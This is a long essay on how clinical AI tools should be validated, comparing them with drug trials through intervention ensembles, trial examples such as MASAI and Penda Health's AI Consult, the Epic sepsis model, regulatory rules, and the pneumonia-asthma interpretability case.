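Ratti and Zuchowski take their model of good evidence from earlier work that London co-wrote. In *The Structure of Clinical Translation*, Kimmelman and London (2015) argue that the main product of drug research is information about how to use a substance. A drug on its own is likely to be useless or poisonous. It helps people only as part of what they call an "intervention ensemble", which includes the patients likely to benefit, the dose, the timing, and any other treatments or checks needed. Lithium, for example, was deadly as a salt substitute but became useful once doctors could control its level in the blood.

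Researchers try to find the best value for each part of the ensemble, such as the dose, and the limits beyond which the treatment stops being useful. Suppose a drug protects the brain best when doctors give it three hours after a stroke. Many patients reach hospital later than that, so doctors need to know how late is too late. *A theoretical framework for early human studies* (Kimmelman, 2012) describes this early work as turning ignorance into risk. At first, researchers don't know what a drug might do to people. Later, they know enough about the likely benefits and harms to estimate probabilities, and they can design a large trial to test those estimates.

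However, trials often leave out people who are old, have several illnesses or take other drugs. Doctors have to decide whether the results apply to these people, and Kimmelman and London say that this judgement "inevitably draws on theory". They cite an estimate that half of all cancer drugs are given for uses not on the label.

This point is important because London went on to defend black boxes. It is consistent with his later essay, which denies that theory can replace trials in showing that a treatment works, but it means that doctors need both to treat individual patients. A doctor who gives lithium to someone unlike the trial participants can draw on what pharmacologists know about the kidneys, while a doctor who uses an opaque tool on an unusual patient has much less to go on.

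The counterpart that Ratti and Zuchowski propose for AI is a "learning ensemble". It covers the conditions under which developers built and tested the tool, measures of how well it performed, and what the tool is for. Side by side, the two kinds of ensemble look roughly like this:

| | Drug | AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| What is under test | Substance, dose, timing and other treatments | Model version, hardware, and what staff do with the output |
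| Where it should work | Diagnosis, age, other illnesses | Kinds of patients, hospitals, equipment and users |
| What counts as success | Survival, symptoms, side effects | Accuracy overall and in subgroups, and whether the output serves its purpose |

A model's purpose matters because the same output can be used in different ways. If a model gives the probability that a mole is cancerous, somebody has to decide what to do when that probability is 80%. A study in which dermatologists weighed the figure against their own examination would not show that the figure could safely replace the examination.

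An ensemble should provide two kinds of assurance. The first is that the tool works under the conditions in which researchers developed and tested it. The second is that a new hospital can judge whether the tool will work there by comparing its own conditions with those. Ratti and Zuchowski have become more cautious about the second. Their 2025 version said that if the conditions match, people can "safely infer" that the tool will be reliable in the new place. The revised version says only that people have reasons to believe it will be.

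London has also applied the idea to AI, as a co-author of *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare* (McCradden, Joshi and colleagues, 2023). The paper's main example is IDx-DR, a system that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The evidence for it covers adults with diabetes who had not been diagnosed with the eye disease. Staff with four hours of training took the photographs in primary care clinics, using standardised cameras. The system identified 87% of cases and correctly cleared 90% of people without the disease.

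Those two percentages can stay the same while the tool becomes much less useful. About 24% of the people in the study had the disease, and 73% of those whom the system flagged really had it. In a clinic where only 5% have the disease, the calculation is:

(0.05 × 0.87) ÷ (0.05 × 0.87 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 0.31

More than two-thirds of specialist referrals would then be false alarms. A clinic could predict this from the published figures without knowing how the model works, which supports the idea that a good ensemble can sometimes substitute for an explanation.

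The ensemble also includes staff. McCradden and colleagues cite research by Madeleine Clare Elish on Sepsis Watch, a tool that warns of severe infection. Its success depended heavily on nurses whose job was to get busy care teams to respond to its warnings. A hospital that installed the software without those nurses would be using a different intervention from the one that worked.

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that a successful trial supports a "bounded claim" about one outcome for one combination of model, clinicians and workflow. For instance, a trial showing that AI-written summaries save doctors time doesn't establish that the summaries keep the clinical meaning of the notes. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) similarly advises treating a single study as evidence about a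 specific configuration. It adds that this matters especially for AI because the systems change quickly and users differ widely in experience.

### How a good trial can mislead a hospital

Suppose a tool advises doctors which patients with a serious infection need intensive care. Without the tool, 10% of patients die, whether or not they were transferred from another hospital. For most patients the tool gives good advice, and only 8% of them die when doctors use it. But transferred patients' records are missing test results, which the tool treats as normal, so it underestimates their risk. Doctors hold back treatment, and 15% of these patients die.

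If *s* is the share of patients whose records the tool misreads, then:

death rate with the tool = 8% × (1 − *s*) + 15% × *s*

| Share misread | Deaths with the tool | Deaths without it |
|---|---|---|
| One-tenth (the trial) | 8.7% | 10% |
| Two-sevenths (about 29%) | 10% | 10% |
| Half | 11.5% | 10% |

The trial's result is correct for the patients who took part, among whom 13 fewer people per thousand died. A hospital that receives half its patients from elsewhere might adopt the tool because of that result, and 15 more people per thousand would then die. The tool saves two lives for every hundred patients it reads correctly and causes five extra deaths for every hundred it misreads, so it does harm overall if it misreads more than 2 ÷ (2 + 5), or two-sevenths, of patients.

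The trial may already contain the information needed to prevent this. With 5,000 patients in each arm, about 435 would die with the tool and 500 without it. Among transferred patients, about 75 would die with the tool and 50 without it, a large enough difference for a statistician to take seriously. But researchers would have to think to look at transferred patients separately. They are more likely to divide the results by age, sex and severity of illness, and transferred patients could be scattered across all of those groups.

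Checking every possible group is a poor solution, as the star signs in ISIS-2 showed. If researchers divided the patients in twenty independent ways that made no real difference, they would still have a 64% chance of finding at least one statistically significant difference at the usual 5% threshold. A difference among transferred patients would be far more convincing if someone had given a reason to expect it beforehand.

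Statisticians can correct for a different mix of patients if they know which differences matter. Here, they would weight the death rate in each group by that group's share of patients in the new hospital. *Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML* (2025) explains that this correction needs two assumptions beyond randomisation. The first is that every kind of patient in the new population had some chance of taking part in the trial, which researchers can check. The second is that new patients respond like trial patients with the same measured characteristics. Researchers can't test this, and can only make it more plausible by measuring the characteristics most likely to alter the effect. If nobody in the trial had recorded which patients were transferred, statisticians couldn't correct for differences in transfers.

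*Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials* (2026) examines how strong an unmeasured factor would have to be to turn a benefit into a harm. In the example, the tool lowers the death rate by two percentage points in one group and raises it by five in the other, the patients it misreads, so the gap between the groups is seven points. The trial found an average benefit of 1.3 points. Dividing 1.3 by 7 shows that the benefit would disappear if the share of misread patients rose by about 19 percentage points. A hospital could use this kind of calculation to decide how worried to be, though it would have to guess the size of the gap.

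### Drugs have this problem too

A drug that helps most people and harms a minority would produce the same table, so the arithmetic is not specific to AI. *Bayesian Propensity Score Predictive Inference for Extending Trial Findings to Target Populations* (2026) cites earlier research suggesting that unrepresentative participants can bias results more than flaws within a study do. According to the paper, the best remedy is to recruit more representative participants, but this is often difficult.

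The HIV trial ACTG 175 is a milder, real case. Combination therapy raised two-year event-free survival by 13 percentage points among the participants. *Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML* reports that when researchers extended the result to a separate group of American patients at an early stage of infection, the estimated gain was 10 points. The benefit was about a quarter smaller, but the treatment still looked well worth having, unlike in the invented example, where the effect reversed.

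A trial's average result can hide a group of patients whom an AI tool harms, but drugs can also do more harm than good in some patients, as beta blockers may in people with asthma. This risk alone doesn't justify holding AI to a higher standard, because the same reasoning would require doctors to stop prescribing most drugs.

Everyone in the lithium arm of a trial gets lithium, however, whereas an AI tool gives different advice to different people. A trial of the tool therefore tests a policy for deciding who gets what. *Subgroup Identification and Individualized Treatment Policies* (2026) warns that such a policy can perform well on average while concentrating its harm in certain groups. It can also fail in a new place, even with similar patients. If standard care differs there, the model may rank patients in the wrong order, because it learned who benefits under the old kind of care. Where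 developers can't retrain the model, the paper recommends using it only for the kinds of patients for whom there is strong trial evidence.

A drug's effects may depend on other treatments too, but doctors can check its label for combinations to avoid. Nobody can write such a label for an AI tool without knowing which changes in care would make its recommendations less reliable.

### Naming the risky patients in advance

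Doctors can often use biology to predict which patients a drug might harm. They don't need a trial to work out that lithium is risky for people with kidney disease, for example. Developers routinely study how the body absorbs a new drug, breaks it down and gets rid of it, which helps them identify a fairly short list of people who may be at higher risk, including those with kidney or liver disease, pregnant women, and people who take certain other medicines. The list also applies from one hospital to another, because kidneys do the same job everywhere.

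But biological predictions of who will benefit have a mixed record. Kimmelman and London describe the cancer drug cetuximab, which regulators approved after trials that included only patients with a particular biological marker. Patients without the marker later turned out to do just as well. Much of the evidence for this came from ordinary care, after years in which those patients might have gone without the drug.

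They also trace the history of sunitinib, another cancer drug, picked at random from those that had been approved. It interferes with the growth of blood vessels that feed tumours. A different drug that does this had worked in bowel cancer, so developers expected sunitinib to work there too. They ran large trials even though bowel cancer patients had not responded in early tests, and the drug failed. Theory was more useful in thyroid cancer. Sunitinib blocks a protein involved in some thyroid tumours, and it had damaged healthy thyroid tissue as a side effect. Physicians in Ireland put these facts together and tried it on a patient with advanced thyroid cancer, who improved.

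Researchers can sometimes identify who is at risk from a drug before they understand the biology. About one in twenty patients who took the HIV drug abacavir had a dangerous allergic reaction. In 2002, two research teams found that most of these patients carried an immune gene variant called HLA-B*57:01. In 2008, a randomised trial of nearly 2,000 patients, led by Simon Mallal, showed that doctors could prevent confirmed reactions by testing for the variant first. The association and the trial were enough to protect patients before researchers had worked out the details of the mechanism.

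This case is encouraging for the Validation View, but it depended on finding a stable feature of the patients. A person carries the gene variant wherever they are treated, and a blood test can detect it. The people at risk from an AI tool may have nothing in common except how their data was recorded. The transferred patients in the invented example are in danger only because their records have blank fields. The danger would disappear if their old hospital started sending complete records, and a new group might be at risk if another hospital changed its software.

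Ratti and Zuchowski give a similar example involving a changing disease. Suppose a model learned early in the pandemic to recognise COVID-19 from symptoms such as cough, fever and loss of smell. Later variants cause these symptoms less often, so the model becomes less accurate. Doctors could predict this if they knew which symptoms the model used. Otherwise, they may find out only when it starts making mistakes.

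That example counts against Ratti and Zuchowski's conclusion that transparency is redundant. They argue that a learning ensemble can manage the risks of opacity without removing it, and for many risks they seem to be right. A hospital could learn from a careful description of the training data that it included no cases of a recent variant. But the hospital could not tell from that description whether the change mattered, because that depends on which symptoms the model relies on. They also recommend explanation methods for detecting shortcuts, where a model relies on something unrelated to the disease.

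Another of their examples, a study of cancer and microbes, depends partly on knowing what a model used. In 2020 Gregory Poore and colleagues reported that a model could identify cancers from traces of microbial DNA with 95% to 100% accuracy. In 2023 Abraham Gihawi and colleagues showed that much of the supposed microbial DNA was probably human. Databases of microbes were known to contain mislabelled human sequences, so an expert could have become suspicious from reading a description of the data. Only someone who knew which microbes the model had picked out could have noticed another warning sign, that some of them live in extreme environments and had never been found in people.

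Testers of AI have some idea where to look for failures. Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found in 2021 that models trained on three large collections of chest X-rays performed worse for underserved patient groups. Under current reporting guidelines, researchers should report AI trial results by subgroup. Most experienced developers would also worry about missing data, unfamiliar scanners, and hospitals where the disease is rarer. But the list of possible problems has no obvious end, whereas pharmacologists can start with the organs that handle a drug.

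One big advantage of software over drugs is that testers can run it on old records as often as they like. They can delete a test result from a thousand records and see how the scores change. They can also compare the model's accuracy on transferred patients with its accuracy on everyone else before it influences anyone's treatment. Nobody can give a patient lithium, then go back and see how the same patient would have responded with weaker kidneys. In the invented example, deleting a few results would expose the fault in an afternoon, even if the model stayed completely opaque. Testers would still have to think of trying this, and old records can't show how doctors will react to a wrong score.

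The comparison with drugs is strong for judging whether a tool helped the patients in a trial. It is weaker for deciding whether a hospital's own patients are similar enough to those in the trial, because doctors usually know more about why a drug might fail than why a tool might. A hospital that can't identify the patients at risk can only monitor its overall death rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 11.5%, it would need about 6,700 patients treated with the tool and as many treated without it. By then, the tool would have caused about 100 extra deaths. If the hospital knew to check transferred patients, it would need only about 680 of them in each group and would detect the problem after about 20 extra deaths.

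## Have clinical AI tools been tested the way drugs are?

The Validation View applies only to tools that have passed adequate tests, so its practical importance depends on how many have. Few tools on the market seem to have been through the kind of trial London wants, which compares a tool with standard care and measures outcomes that matter to patients.

### Counting the trials

A 2022 review, summarised in Harvard AIM's *AI in randomized clinical trials*, found only 41 randomised trials of machine learning tools, although researchers had published more than 50,000 articles on AI and medicine in the previous decade. None of the 41 followed every recommendation in the reporting guidelines for such trials.

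Researchers have run many more trials since then. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, includes 54 randomised trials. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care*, whose search runs to April 2026, found 31 in heart care alone, with nearly 1.7 million patients, so 54 is probably too low a total for all of medicine. Some of these trials have little to do with diagnosis or treatment decisions. One of the 54 tested whether messages chosen by an algorithm got 168 adults with diabetes and depression to walk more.

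Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, have attracted a lot of research but few trials. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) identified 4,609 studies of their use in clinical medicine between January 2022 and September 2025. More than three-quarters used simulated cases or exam-style questions. Of the 1,048 that used data from real patients, 19 were prospective randomised trials.

The record looks worse if we start with the products on sale. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, examined every AI device that the FDA had authorised by early December 2025. They could link only 34 of the 1,357 to a registered trial, and not all of those trials were randomised. For 28 of the 34, the trial's main measure was diagnostic accuracy or another surrogate. For three, it was an outcome such as death,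 serious illness or quality of life. Of the 1,059 radiology devices, three were linked to a registered trial of any kind.

These figures are probably too low. Abulibdeh and colleagues found registered trials mainly by following links in the FDA's own summaries, so they could easily have missed a trial that a university ran independently. Also, not every device needs a trial with deaths as the outcome. If a program only measures heart volume on a scan, checking its measurements against an expert's may be enough. But even if the true number of devices with patient-outcome trials were ten times higher, it would be about 2% of the total. To sell a new drug in the United States, a company normally has to run trials showing that it works.

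More devices meet a looser standard. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, looked for any public study of how a device performed in a clinical setting. They found one for 505 of 903 devices, or 56%. Companies later recalled 2.6% of the devices that had such a study and 7.8% of those known to have none. That suggests testing helps, but the difference shrinks when the researchers account for other features of the devices. They then estimate a typical device's chance of recall within a year at 3.7% with a study and 4.9% without one, and both estimates are very uncertain.

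### Trials that followed patients

The Taiwanese trial of the ECG alert is one of the few to have measured deaths. Only high-risk tracings triggered a message, so if the alert worked, it should have helped mainly the patients with those tracings. In an analysis that Lin and colleagues planned in advance, the risk of death among those patients was about 31% lower in the alert group.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on MASAI, the largest completed trial of AI in breast screening, which randomised 105,934 Swedish women. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Sweden. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also helped radiologists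 find suspicious areas.

The first results, in 2023, covered 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that radiologists found 6.1 cancers per thousand women with AI and 5.1 without it, and that false positives were equally common. The difference in detection wasn't quite statistically significant, but the results made it unlikely that AI was causing radiologists to miss cancers. In the later results, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per thousand women with AI and 5.0 without it, and their reading workload fell by 44%.

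Finding more cancers isn't necessarily good for patients, because some would never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, those diagnosed after a clear screen and before the next one is due. There were 1.55 per thousand women screened with AI and 1.76 per thousand screened without it, a ratio of 0.88. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI method if they could rule out a rate more than 20% higher than without AI. The confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the method narrowly passed, but the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

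With AI, radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per thousand women at screening, but only about 0.2 fewer per thousand appeared in the following two years. Without AI, most of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later screen or never. The European panel thinks the gain is real because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. The panel may be right, but it would take many more years of follow-up to find out whether fewer women die.

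*Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports on another trial, ScreenTrustMRI, of women whose mammograms looked clear but whom an AI model rated as high risk. Those who had an extra MRI scan had a rate of "early detection failure" less than a fifth of the others' rate. This is good evidence for offering the scan to women whom the model flags, but weaker evidence for the model itself, because MRI also finds cancers that mammograms miss in other women.

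A much larger trial has just begun. According to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026), it is expected to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years.

### A language model in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. In 2025 Penda tested AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during the visit. The tool shows a green, yellow or red signal, and clinicians have to acknowledge a red one before continuing. Each signal comes with a short reason and a suggested action, so AI Consult explains more than the ECG alert does, although nobody can follow how GPT-4o produces the signal or the reason.

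The first results were encouraging. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult. Independent physicians who read the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. Every clinician who answered a survey said the tool had improved their care. When staff telephoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

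*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial in 16 clinics, with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

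The raw figures slightly favour the comparison group and the adjusted ones favour the tool, probably because the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with AI Consult and 401 saw one without it, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. If patients at the first clinic were more likely to get worse whoever treated them, the raw comparison would make the tool look less useful than it was.

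The trial didn't rule out a benefit from AI Consult. Treatment failures were so rare that a trial would need roughly 10,800 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, even if each patient's result were independent. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so the number needed is higher. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that the tool was safe and that any benefit is probably modest.

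The results do show why it's risky to judge such a tool by its effect on clinicians' notes. As in the earlier study, experts who read the trial's notes thought the diagnoses and treatment plans were better with AI. But the trial found no clear difference in how often clinicians used antibiotics correctly or diagnosed high blood pressure or malnutrition. A tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes will tend to impress anyone who grades the notes, whether or not patients get better care.

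Clinicians often didn't follow the tool's suggestions, which may be another reason for the disappointing result. Experts reviewed 1,000 of its red alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only about 20% of these cases and partly in another 57%. A more accurate model would not necessarily lead clinicians to follow its advice more often.

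People who use the tool can still feel sure that it works, as surgeons did about radical mastectomy. Michigan Public (2026) quotes a clinician named Njeri, who credits AI Consult with catching a child's serious illness: "That's something I would have missed on any other day." Njeri may well be right about that child, but one memorable success doesn't show how often the tool made no difference or did harm.

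In *Safety of a large language model based clinical decision support* (2026), reviewers found that a language model made actively harmful recommendations in 115 visits (7.8%). In 67 of those visits, the recommendation ended up in the final notes. In 118 visits, the tool completely removed a risk present in the clinician's first notes, so the benefits and harms were similar in number.

Tests on simulated cases can give a very different impression. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* in which its MAI-DxO system and generalist physicians worked through such cases by asking questions and ordering tests. According to Microsoft AI's own account, *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), the system was right on 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while physicians with reference materials were right on 36%. On more typical emergency cases,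 Microsoft AI reports 80% and 47%. This is a large advantage in diagnostic skill, and GPT-4o is much older than the best models now available. But no patient's treatment depended on the answers, and the system didn't have to persuade a busy clinician to act, so in drug development a result like this would be a reason to start a trial.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic, which makes the electronic record software many American hospitals use, supplied them with a model that predicts sepsis. By 2021 hundreds of hospitals were using the model, although the FDA had not reviewed it and researchers outside the company had published little evidence about it.

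Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They measured how often the model gave a higher score to a patient with sepsis than to one without it, where 50% is no better than guessing. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, but the Michigan result was 63%. At the threshold the hospital used, the model missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, yet it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis.

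Epic disputed the findings, but in 2022 it released a revised version and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. In 2024 another Michigan team, led by Fahad Kamran, reported that the original model did little better than chance when they counted only the scores from before doctors had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection in the blood. The model seems to have been picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis.

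The case is mainly a warning about untested tools, though it is often used as one about black boxes. Epic's model was a fairly conventional statistical formula that weighted and added up dozens of items from the patient's record. Outsiders couldn't examine it properly because Epic kept it secret, not because it was too complex to follow. An ordinary validation study was enough to reveal its poor performance. Knowing the inputs helped explain the poor performance, since one of them was whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics.

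Michigan's hospital had already switched off the model's alerts in April 2020 because patients with COVID-19 were setting off so many. Wong and colleagues found that the daily number of sepsis alerts across 24 American hospitals rose by 43% in the early weeks of the pandemic, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The hospitals were now using the same model on a different mix of patients, which researchers call drift.

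### Why trials of AI are harder to interpret

Randomisation serves the same purpose in a trial of AI as in a trial of a drug. Genin and Grote (2021) argue in *Randomized Controlled Trials in Medical AI* that most of the difficulties specific to AI come afterwards.

One difficulty is blinding. A drug company can give the comparison group an identical dummy pill, but a doctor usually notices whether software is offering advice. Doctors who feel they are competing with the software may try harder than usual, and those who dislike it may ignore good advice. EMJ's *AI Boosts Cardiovascular Care Outcomes* reports that limited blinding and a lack of dummy systems are still common weaknesses in trials of AI for heart care.

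Blinding is possible, though. In a 2020 trial of software that spots polyps during a colonoscopy, Pu Wang and colleagues built a fake version that highlighted bubbles and folds in the bowel wall. A senior doctor watched the real or fake alerts on a second screen and pointed them out with a laser, so the doctor doing the examination didn't know which system was in use. Genin and Grote think this design made things worse because it compared doctors who had help with doctors whom the researchers were deliberately distracting, which would exaggerate the benefit and could put patients at risk. They suggest comparing three groups of patients, whose doctors get alerts from the software, alerts from a person in another room, or no alerts. Another option is to give every doctor the software but vary how often it intervenes.

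Trials of AI also test the clinician and the tool together. Genin and Grote cite a study of skin cancer diagnosis by Philipp Tschandl and colleagues, in which less experienced doctors gained a lot from AI and experts gained very little. If a trial happened to put its junior doctors in the AI group, it would overestimate the benefit for more experienced doctors. This is a serious risk in small trials, and several early ones had only four to eight doctors. If three senior and three junior doctors take part and researchers randomly choose three to use the tool, there is a one in ten chance that all the senior doctors end up in the same group.

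Genin and Grote recommend randomising patients instead, so that each doctor uses the tool for some patients and not for others. The Kenyan researchers rejected this because a clinician who learns from the tool would treat the comparison patients differently too. Their worry was reasonable, because in the earlier Penda study the share of visits in the AI group that started with a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, apparently because clinicians learned to avoid the mistakes that triggered the alerts. Randomising clinicians is probably better if they learn from the tool and there are enough of them to balance the groups, as there were in Kenya.

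The effect may also change over time. In a short trial, doctors are still getting used to the software. Years later they may ignore it or depend on it too much, and young doctors who have always had it may never develop the skills of the doctors in the trial. Genin and Grote therefore want longer trials and research into how the tool changes doctors' decisions as well as whether patients do better.

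A tablet of lithium carbonate contains the same compound as it did in 1949, but developers update AI models every few months or years, so the version in use may differ from the one tested in a trial. The MASAI trial used version 1.7 of a program called Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares that version with version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older one. The two versions performed almost the same on interval cancers.

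The update looks like an improvement, but in MASAI a score of 10 also determined whether a second radiologist read the mammogram, so a hospital that installs version 2.1 is using a somewhat different screening method from the one in the trial. It can keep the old version, which has better evidence, or switch to the new one, which is probably more accurate. Running both versions on the same old mammograms is a sensible compromise, as long as the new version is used in the same way. A similar comparison on old cases would not be enough for AI Consult, which Penda designed to work with any language model, not just GPT-4o. A different model might phrase its advice differently or raise more red alerts, and clinicians' reactions to the advice were a large part of what the trial tested.

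### What regulators require

Most AI devices reach the American market through a procedure called 510(k), in which the manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. Abulibdeh and colleagues point out that the older device may itself have had little testing, so a gap in the evidence can pass from one product to the next. Since 2022, US law has also allowed a manufacturer to submit a plan for future changes to a device. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application.

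The exemption for some decision support software comes from a law passed in 2016. To qualify, the software must let a health professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, support the professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, work with medical information about a patient or about medicine in general, and not analyse medical images or signals such as ECGs. The last condition rules out the ECG alert and the mammogram tools, however well someone explains their outputs.

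The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. The agency now says it won't enforce the device rules against software that makes a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. It recommends that developers satisfy the independent review requirement by describing the data and methods behind the recommendations and the results of any validation. So the FDA treats evidence about the tool as a whole as part of the "basis" of a recommendation.

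The American exemption fits neither the Validation View nor the Explanation View, because both require testing and the exemption lets a company avoid the FDA's review by making its software easier to check. Software that a doctor can check may well be safer, because the doctor can catch some of its mistakes. But a clear rule can still be wrong, as the untested checklist for heart attacks would be, and a doctor who agrees with the reasoning behind it might not notice.

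The EU's AI Act adds a transparency requirement to the testing that medical device law already demands. Article 13 requires high-risk systems, which include most AI that needs outside review as a medical device, to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Manufacturers must also provide instructions that cover accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, any features that help explain the output. The words "where applicable" suggest that a tool without such features could still comply, although researchers disagree about this.

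Article 13 does not yet apply to medical devices. It was originally due to apply from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to August 2028 at the latest.

In Australia, companies generally have to enter medical software in a national register before they can supply it, and the evidence they need depends on the software's risk. A language model counts as a medical device if its developer intends it for a medical purpose. Rules that took effect in 2021 exempt some decision support software from registration. To be exempt, the software must not directly analyse images or signals from another device, must only support a health professional's recommendations, and must not replace the professional's judgement. These conditions resemble the American ones, but they don't require that the professional be able to review the basis for a recommendation. Exempt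 software still has to meet basic standards of safety and performance, and its supplier has to notify the regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration.

### A procedure for hospitals

Permission to sell a tool doesn't settle whether a particular hospital should use it. In *When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?*, Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu (2026) propose a procedure for deciding this, and it doesn't require the tool to be interpretable. They compare opaque tools to paracetamol and statins, although statins are a poor example because researchers know which enzyme they block.

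The hospital makes three checks. It first asks whether there is a reasonable scientific case that the tool can do the job. It then looks for practical, ethical and legal obstacles, such as old equipment, biased data or unclear liability. Finally it weighs the likely harms against the likely benefits, and puts the tool in one of three classes:

| Class | What the hospital should do | Example |
|---|---|---|
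| Standard use (minimal risk) | Start using the tool and monitor the results | Writing discharge summaries |
| Innovative use (moderate risk) | Get ethics approval, keep staff checking the output, and run a randomised trial or similar comparison | Judging how urgent emergency cases are |
| Experimental use (high risk) | Get ethics approval, keep staff checking the output, and begin with early studies of safety and usefulness | Choosing embryos for IVF |

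A tool can move between classes as evidence accumulates or its developers change it, so the procedure handles updates better than a single approval would. The hospital also has to consider the cost and offer patients a choice if they will interact with the tool directly.

To estimate the risk, Allen and colleagues multiply three things:

risk = probability of harm × severity of harm × uncertainty

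They define uncertainty as 1 divided by the hospital's confidence in its estimates, a number between 0 and 1. If a harm has a probability of 10% and a severity score of 50, the risk is 0.1 × 50 × 1 = 5 with full confidence and 0.1 × 50 × 2 = 10 with a confidence of one-half. The formula is suitably cautious because it rates a tool as riskier when the evidence is poor.

But they use the same formula for benefits, which can't be right if a hospital takes it literally. A benefit with a probability of 10% and a value of 50 would also count for 5 if the evidence were excellent and 10 if it were weak, so a tool would look more beneficial the less a hospital knew about it. Multiplying benefits by confidence would make more sense, and would reduce the 10 to 2.5. The mistake may do little damage in practice, because Allen and colleagues set no numerical thresholds and leave the final weighing to a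 discussion among clinicians.

A bigger concern is how easily a tool can avoid a trial. It can pass the first check on expert opinion, a physiological rationale or even evidence from fields such as finance. That may be enough to justify further study, but a tool in the standard class goes straight into use. Allen and colleagues put AI for analysing diagnostic images in that class, and most of the AI devices the FDA has authorised are in radiology. London would want such a tool compared prospectively with standard care first. In breast screening, that comparison took more than 100,000 women, and monitoring at a single hospital could not have detected a difference of one or two interval cancers per ten thousand women.

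## Can looking inside a model catch errors that testing misses?

A model that predicts outcomes accurately can still produce dangerous recommendations. The best-known example comes from an American project in the mid-1990s that studied whether machine learning could help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. A model would estimate each patient's risk of death, and doctors would admit those at high risk and treat the others at home.

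In the project described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), the most accurate models were neural networks. Another method produced readable rules, including one that gave pneumonia patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of death than other patients. Asthma actually makes pneumonia more dangerous, but hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than average. The data described each patient with 46 features, such as age, blood tests and X-ray findings, but none of them recorded a stay in intensive care.

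Nobody saw the asthma rule in the neural networks, but the researchers assumed that the networks had learned it too. They could have repaired that fault, for example by retraining the networks without asthmatic patients, but they didn't know what other faults there might be. Perhaps pregnant women also got extra care and so looked safe to send home. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression, a simple weighted sum. It had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but they could change that weight by hand.

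Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, of whom about 11% had died. They used a newer kind of interpretable model that adds up separate contributions:

risk score = baseline + contributions of single features + contributions of pairs of features

The score is the logarithm of the odds of death, so one extra point raises a 10% risk to about 23%. A person can graph what each of the model's 56 terms contributes to the score. The graph for age is flat up to 50 and climbs steeply from the late sixties to about 90.

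The asthma pattern appeared again. Two other graphs showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, which nobody in the original project had noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, since people with these conditions may get help sooner and be treated more aggressively. An odd gap in the heart rate graph led them to discover that the data contained no rates between 40 and 120, apparently because whoever prepared the data had entered normal rates as zero.

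### What an accuracy test would have shown

London denies that this story shows a need for interpretable models. The model was right about asthmatic patients' risk of dying under existing care, and doctors could even use it to find people who need more care than they now get. The mistake was to use the same predictions to decide who could do without hospital care, which depends on what would happen if their care changed. London would restrict such a model to the decisions for which it has been tested.

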